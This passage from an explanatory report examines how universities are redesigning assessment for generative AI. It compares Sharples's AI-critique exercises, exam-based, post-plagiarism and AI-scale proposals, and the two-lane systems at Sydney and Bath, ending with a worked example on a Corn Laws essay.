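Sharples also wanted students to work openly with AI text. In the simplest exercise, the teacher generates several essays on a topic, and students criticise them and write better ones. In another, which he later called the "Possibility Engine", each student gets several AI answers to an open question, judges them against the marking criteria and uses them in an essay. Sharples took both ideas from a reply to one of his Twitter discussions. In his "Socratic Opponent", students argue with ChatGPT, alone or in a group, and then each write an argumentative essay. The Karolinska slides add a design exercise in which students brainstorm and plan with ChatGPT, then write a critique of the process and the result.

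In September 2022, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez gave as an example two answers from GPT-3, which they had asked to compare how Marx and Nietzsche analysed the problems of nineteenth-century European society. One answer contrasts Marx the materialist with Nietzsche the "idealist". In the other, both men worry about industrial accidents and the spread of disease. A student who has read some Nietzsche could object to both, since Nietzsche fiercely criticised idealism and industrial accidents were not his main concern. Comparing the answers also shows that the same program can produce quite different accounts in an equally confident tone.

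The exercise gets harder as the models improve. Students can no longer count on finding an invented reference, so they need to know the subject well enough to notice a weak argument or a missing point of view. The Open University's version helps by giving them the module's own sources to check against. Students analyse an AI explanation, compare it with those sources and then reflect on one of its limitations.

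AI can also write the criticism, as GPT-3 did when Sharples had it comment on an essay. These exercises are therefore safer as classroom work than as unsupervised work that counts towards a grade.

Assignments that require AI can also exclude students who refuse to use it on environmental or ethical grounds. The QAA found that some universities never require students to use AI, while others do and offer no alternative to objectors. If the teacher generates the essays, as in Sharples's simplest version, no student has to use a chatbot.

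### What the Stanford review found about learning

It is unclear whether students learn from such exercises. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and learning in Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Schwartz covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). The reviewers found 52 papers, from a collection of 1,686, that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce the work, but neither use helped consistently. Although the review focuses on schools, much of the evidence about students comes from universities.

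In a trial close to the situation of a student with an essay to write, Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic at the end and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay lost their advantage in quality when they later wrote an essay without AI. This last comparison was exploratory, because students chose how to use AI, and those who chose drafting may have differed in other ways.

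These results give some support to Sharples's exercises, in which students question and compare AI's answers and then write something themselves. However, the trials mostly tested tutoring, feedback and help with tasks. The trial most like his exercises was small, with 42 undergraduates. Students who had to answer a question before consulting AI rated AI as less credible than did students who could use it freely. Telling students to verify AI's output made no significant difference.

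That is a weak reason to have students write their own answer before they see any from AI (the reverse of the Possibility Engine's order), because the trial measured trust and not learning. Another trial found no significant learning benefit from making students attempt a task before they got access to AI.

### Redesign in universities

Redesign is now common in British universities. In surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute and Kortext, the share of students who said their assessment had changed in response to generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. The QAA cites these figures in *The Perfect Storm* and found the same trend in its own reviews of universities and colleges. Authentic assessment was the most common response, and others included orals, drafts, practical demonstrations and tasks in which students criticise AI output. Sharples recommended most of these changes,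 though many other people did too, and the figures don't measure whether assessment improved.

Staff at the QAA's discussions worried most about workload. A portfolio of plans and drafts takes longer to mark than a final essay, and one participant described a "ripple of fear" among assessors at the prospect of 70 pages of evidence. Exams need rooms big enough for large cohorts. Many of the changes Sharples favoured require staff time that universities with shrinking budgets may not have.

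Process-based assessment can also make students feel watched. Some students told the QAA that it seemed like a check for cheating, and a staff member said students could feel they were being assessed in almost every class. The QAA spoke to only 26 students, who had volunteered and were mostly student representatives, so their answers can't show how widespread the feeling is. Sharples's 2022 design may make students feel less watched than having to submit every draft, since they hand in one report and get feedback to use in the next piece. A teacher could also leave early drafts unmarked.

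Teachers make many of these changes on their own, so rules can differ between modules on the same degree. A department could reduce both the inconsistency and the marking by planning assessment across the whole degree and using the most expensive methods only where it most needs to know what a student can do.

Some students also told the QAA that courses were no longer teaching essay writing and referencing properly because staff now expected students to use AI for both. A department that replaces its essays still has to teach students to write. Sharples had not suggested that students could do without either skill, and in 2023 he told Civinini that, to prosper in a world full of AI-generated text, they "will have to be able to write better than a computer".

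## How other educators' proposals compare

Most people advising teachers on AI in these years agreed with Sharples that a take-home essay no longer shows what a student can do alone. Advice from Jisc, the British agency for technology in education, closely resembles his. Attewell's *Exploring AI and assessment* sorts the options into avoiding, outrunning or embracing AI, and an earlier Jisc list ends with "adapt". Together, the two lists largely match Sharples's four responses. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education who replied to Sharples in 2022, expected employers to judge people's actual professional work, which would make assessment unnecessary. Five other proposals differ more sharply from Sharples's.

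### Supervised exams

In his January 2023 blog post *What about ChatGPT?*, Barnaby Lenon, dean of education at the University of Buckingham, predicted the end of unsupervised coursework. Like Sharples, he thought bans would fail, because nobody can police what students do on their phones. But he concluded that schools and universities should rely on traditional invigilated exams, without books or notes. He called this the fairest system and valued exams for making students memorise things.

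Lenon believed that many students can't resist cheating, often because they fear that others will cheat and overtake them. He also pointed to GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. The regulator, Ofqual, cut back GCSE coursework in 2015, partly because schools and parents were giving pupils so much help. Many pupils had done brilliantly in coursework and terribly in written exams, which Lenon took as a sign of something "dodgy". He was probably right in some cases, but some honest pupils who do well with weeks to read and revise will also do badly in a timed exam.

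Exams give good evidence of what students know and can write without AI, but they need rooms and invigilators and can't cover work that takes longer than an afternoon. Lenon considered having students do coursework under supervision in class, roughly as Scotland now does with first drafts, but dismissed it as "horribly boring". Sharples would use exams sparingly and wants students to learn with AI, whereas Lenon thought AI was damaging because it makes people less willing to memorise. Margaret Bearman, who researches assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Civinini that going back to exam halls and handwriting was "retrograde".

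### Post-plagiarism

In *Postplagiarism and the Remaking of Education, 2000 to 2050*, Sarah Eaton (2026) takes almost the opposite view to Lenon. She expects that during the 2030s mixed human and AI writing will become routine, much as calculators did, and thinks it is futile to police the boundary between the two. Students could hand work over to AI, but they would still be responsible for the result and credit the people they learned from.

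Eaton's premise is partly right because even the best detectors do badly on human writing that AI has polished. She expects students to produce writing close to this. Her forecast of student behaviour rests partly on small studies, one of which covered eleven business undergraduates.

Post-plagiarism does not by itself make an assessment secure, since a student can accept responsibility for an essay without being able to explain it. Eaton therefore wants teachers to assess reasoning and judgement, and she expects them to look more at how students learn and less at the finished product. This is close to Sharples's process-based assessment and takes similar staff time. It is also in tension with her wish to end surveillance, since it can leave students feeling watched.

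She goes further than Sharples in wanting universities to rethink the definition of plagiarism. But she still sees a place for supervised work, and cites with approval a plan for Ontario secondary schools that separates supervised, AI-free tasks from open ones.

### Telling students how much AI they may use

A teacher who accepts some AI use still has to tell students what is acceptable. The best-known tool for this is the AI Assessment Scale, in which the teacher chooses one of five levels for each task. Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024) updated their earlier version of the scale in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*.

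| Level | What students may use AI for | Example from Perkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Nothing, and staff supervise | A handwritten exercise in a writing course |
| 2. AI-assisted planning | Developing ideas and plans | A storyboard for a documentary |
| 3. AI-assisted task completion | Drafting, editing and analysis, which the student then evaluates | The write-up of a lab experiment |
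| 4. Full AI | Anything that helps with the task | A third-year programming assignment |
| 5. AI exploration | New uses that students and teachers design together | A system that gives dancers feedback on their movements |

In the original scale, level 1 was only an instruction not to use AI, and students at level 3 had to attach their own unedited text as an appendix. Perkins and colleagues dropped the appendix because nobody could verify it, and they now say level 1 needs supervision. They also admit that at level 2 a teacher can't confine AI to the planning stage. In their storyboard example, the teacher can judge how well students plan a sequence of shots whether or not they use AI, so going beyond the permitted level does little harm.

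The scale is popular, probably because a teacher can start using it in an afternoon. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) reports that it had been translated into more than thirty languages by June 2026. Redesigning a task to fit its level takes much longer, and Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that some teachers have made only superficial changes. They cite a 2024 study led by Furze as early evidence that the scale improves results and reduces misconduct, and they call for more research. A fall in misconduct would be hard to interpret, because when a university permits more uses of AI, fewer uses count as misconduct.

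Sharples also wanted clear guidelines, but he put more effort into designing tasks. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that guidelines alone are close to useless for assessment. They use "discursive" for changes that consist of instructions students can ignore, such as being told to use AI only for editing a take-home essay. "Structural" changes alter the task itself, and in a summary on the news site Stuff they give the example of replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks. They say that schemes modelled on traffic lights create an "enforcement illusion", because a university has no equivalent of the police officer who stops a driver at a red light.

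In passages reprinted in *Universities' (and teachers') cheap talk on generative AI and assessment* (2025), Corbin and colleagues accept that unsupervised work suits arguments that students develop over time. For such work they recommend checkpoints, such as live discussions of a student's developing ideas, and later tasks that build on earlier ones. Sharples's 2022 sequence of report, feedback and reflection links its tasks in this way. But his students could do all of it at home with a chatbot, while Corbin and colleagues want the teacher to confirm at some point that the student is doing the thinking. Their checkpoints take staff time, as do the oral exams that Sharples reserved for suspected misconduct.

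Corbin and colleagues also claim that purely discursive changes probably do more harm than good, but their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure any harm. Carrigan (2026), replying on his blog, defends instructions as a way to start conversations about AI and let shared norms develop. He also argues that clear expectations help universities focus their misconduct procedures. Instructions help the many students who want to follow the rules but are unsure what the rules are, although instructions give the marker no evidence about who followed them.

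### The two-lane system

Danny Liu, who co-wrote *Talk is cheap*, had already helped to devise a structural scheme at the University of Sydney in 2023. The university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* explains the scheme. Lane 1 consists of secure assessments, which students take in person under supervision, and the examiner can permit or forbid AI. An architecture department that teaches students to use image generators could, for instance, assess them in a mock meeting with a client. Lane 2 consists of open, unsupervised assessments in which students can use any AI they like. Teachers advise students on which uses help them learn but, according to slides from the university, may not restrict AI in these tasks.

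The rule excludes the middle levels of Perkins and colleagues' scale from unsupervised work. Sydney staff adapted an early version of the scale in June 2023, but the university now tells teachers not to apply any scale in lane 2. It argues that a rule nobody can enforce makes the mark a less valid measure of what the student can do. Perkins and colleagues reply that teachers and students still need more guidance than two broad categories provide.

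Sydney admits that secure assessment is "expensive, intrusive, and inconvenient", so it plans these assessments across a whole degree rather than requiring one in every unit. In one model, students must pass a secure task at the end of each year. In theory, students who let AI do their open work would learn little and then fail the secure tasks.

Whether they fail depends on how the department combines the marks. The university suggests that open work should probably count for more because students put more effort into it. Suppose an open essay counts for 60% and a supervised exam for 40%. A student who gets 70 for an essay that AI wrote and 20 in the exam finishes with 50, which is normally a pass. The same student would fail if the department also required a pass in the exam. The university mentions that some disciplines are considering such a requirement, with open tasks graded only as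 pass or fail. Without a rule like this, the two lanes don't make the final grade much more trustworthy.

The University of Sydney is also much more sceptical than Sharples about setting tasks that are hard for AI. Its *ChatGPT is old news* (2023) warned that such redesigns would work only for a while, citing research in which GPT wrote better reflections than humans did and pointing out that students could give the software their class materials. These objections apply directly to the reflective, contextualised work Sharples recommended. But Sharples and Pérez y Pérez had come close to the two-lane idea in September 2022 with their mix of open and AI-free assignments.

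Critics worry about students who do badly under exam conditions. *The off-ramp*, a blog post, argues that the two-lane approach will undo progress on inclusive education, because only secure tasks will count as proof that someone deserves a degree. Sydney answers that secure tasks can include orals and practical work, with adjustments and more than one attempt.

### How far universities use two lanes in 2026

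The University of Sydney said it planned to sort its assessments into the two lanes during 2025, first for that year's second semester and then for the first semester of 2026. Curtin University, in Western Australia, has allowed staff to restrict AI only in secure assessments since 1 January 2026, and it has switched off Turnitin's AI detector. In New Zealand, the University of Auckland will apply a two-lane system across the university by 2027, according to *Two Lanes, One Question* by its students' association, AUSA.

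Britain is further behind. The QAA's reviewers found two-lane models at British universities, but *The Perfect Storm* describes them as more often a stated intention than established practice. The University of Bath is an exception. In 2024–25 it used a traffic-light scheme with three categories, as explained in its guide *The Two-Lane Approach to GenAI Assessment Categorisation* (2023, since updated). It replaced that scheme with two lanes in September 2026.

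The University of Bath's *Teaching and assessing in the Two-Lane framework* (2026) puts all written coursework in the open lane, including essays for which teachers used to forbid AI. Even an exam counts as open if students could feasibly access an AI tool. Staff should explain which uses of AI are helpful or harmful, but they no longer forbid specific uses. Misusing AI is not itself an offence at Bath, although it can contribute to offences such as plagiarism or fabrication.

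Staff on many courses may mostly relabel existing assessments in the first year. Bath tells staff to assign each assessment to a lane now and to think about how their assessment strategy should change for 2027–28. Calling an essay "open" removes a rule that nobody could enforce, but it doesn't make the essay better evidence of what the student has learned.

Some Bath staff have gone further. In *Teaching in the Open Lane*, Mason, Piwek and colleagues (2026) describe a final-year sports unit in which students take roles such as physiotherapist or coach and prepare an athlete's case. They discuss the case in a 20-minute group meeting, then each record a presentation explaining how the meeting shaped the proposed treatment. Sharples would probably like this assignment because it is authentic and requires students to talk to each other. The student comments that Mason and colleagues quote are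 enthusiastic, but they don't measure what anyone learned.

There is also little evidence on the system as a whole. The QAA's finding is about how many universities have put two lanes into practice, not whether the system works. A useful evaluation would compare the same students' marks on open and secure work, and check whether students who relied on AI in the open tasks later failed the secure ones.

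### One history essay under six approaches

Suppose a university sets 60 second-year students a 2,000-word coursework essay on why Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. Each proposal would change what the students do and what their teacher could honestly certify. The example doesn't come from the proposals, so the table applies their general advice to it.

| Approach | What the student does | What the teacher can certify |
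|---|---|---|
| Sharples | Researches a related question, writes a report, gets feedback and writes a reflection on it | The quality of the report and reflection, but not who wrote them |
| Lenon | Answers an unseen question on the topic in an exam hall, from memory | What the student knows and can argue alone in the time available |
| Eaton | Writes the essay with AI if it helps, credits sources and documents the process | That the student has taken responsibility for the essay and given an account of how it developed |
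| Perkins and colleagues | Follows the level the teacher chose, for example using AI only to plan | At level 1, the student's own ability; at higher levels, the quality of the work but not that the student kept to the level |
| University of Sydney | Writes the essay with any AI, then takes a secure assessment later in the degree | The quality of the essay now, and the student's own ability after the secure assessment |
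| Corbin and colleagues | Discusses the argument with the teacher at set points while writing the essay | That the student could explain and develop the argument, though AI may have written the prose |

The University of Sydney's *Why feedback matters (and matters more) for open assessments* tells staff to judge how well the open essay connects ideas and justifies claims, and to give less credit for fluency. Markers would not try to work out how a student had produced the essay. A student who attributes the repeal of the Corn Laws entirely to the Irish famine would lose marks for ignoring the long campaign against them, whether or not a chatbot had suggested the argument.

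The proposals require very different amounts of staff time. Two ten-minute discussions with each of the 60 students take 20 hours. One exam for all of them takes a large room and a few hours of invigilation, so Lenon's proposal probably needs the least staff time to show what every student can do unaided. Sharples's version needs detailed feedback on 60 reports and a second round of marking. If the teacher gave some of that feedback in person and asked questions about the report, Sharples's version would come close to what Corbin and colleagues recommend.

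### Learning or trustworthy grades

Sharples judges an assignment mainly by whether it helps students learn. A student who reflects honestly on feedback about the Corn Laws report will probably learn a good deal, even if another student could fake the reflection. The two-lane system and Dawson's *Assessment design for a time of AI* start from whether the university can trust the result. Dawson writes in the slides that validity matters more than cheating. Even permitted AI use can make a grade misleading if the task was supposed to show that the student can write.

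Dawson warns that universities can't replace all their assessments of a subject with assessments of how students use or criticise AI. A student may be good at finding faults in a chatbot's account of the Corn Laws and still be unable to write one. Dawson's warning would limit how far a course can rely on Sharples's exercises with AI output.

The strongest objection to Sharples's approach is that open coursework can't certify a student's own ability. Two students may both get 68 for an essay, one after three weeks in the library and the other after ten minutes with a chatbot. An employer or master's programme that relies on the grade is partly guessing at what each student can do alone.

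The strongest reply is that exams test a narrower set of abilities. A historian has to find sources, notice when they conflict, and sometimes abandon an argument after a week's work. Students can't show much of this in a three-hour exam without books. If only exams counted, students would have less reason to practise these skills, and departments might spend less time teaching them.

The reply doesn't answer the objection, because open coursework can't show whose work it is. But it is a good argument against Lenon's plan to rely on exams. Sydney suggests a compromise for the humanities, in which students complete a final writing task through short supervised exercises and an oral. Examiners could then question students closely about sources and choices that took weeks of work. This would cost more than an exam. The oral would not show that a student could have written the essay alone, but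 the supervised exercises would help show it.

Supervision may become less reliable. Eaton points out that finding AI glasses on a student does not prove the student got help from them. Sydney expects secure assessment to take more and more work as companies build AI into glasses and hearing aids.
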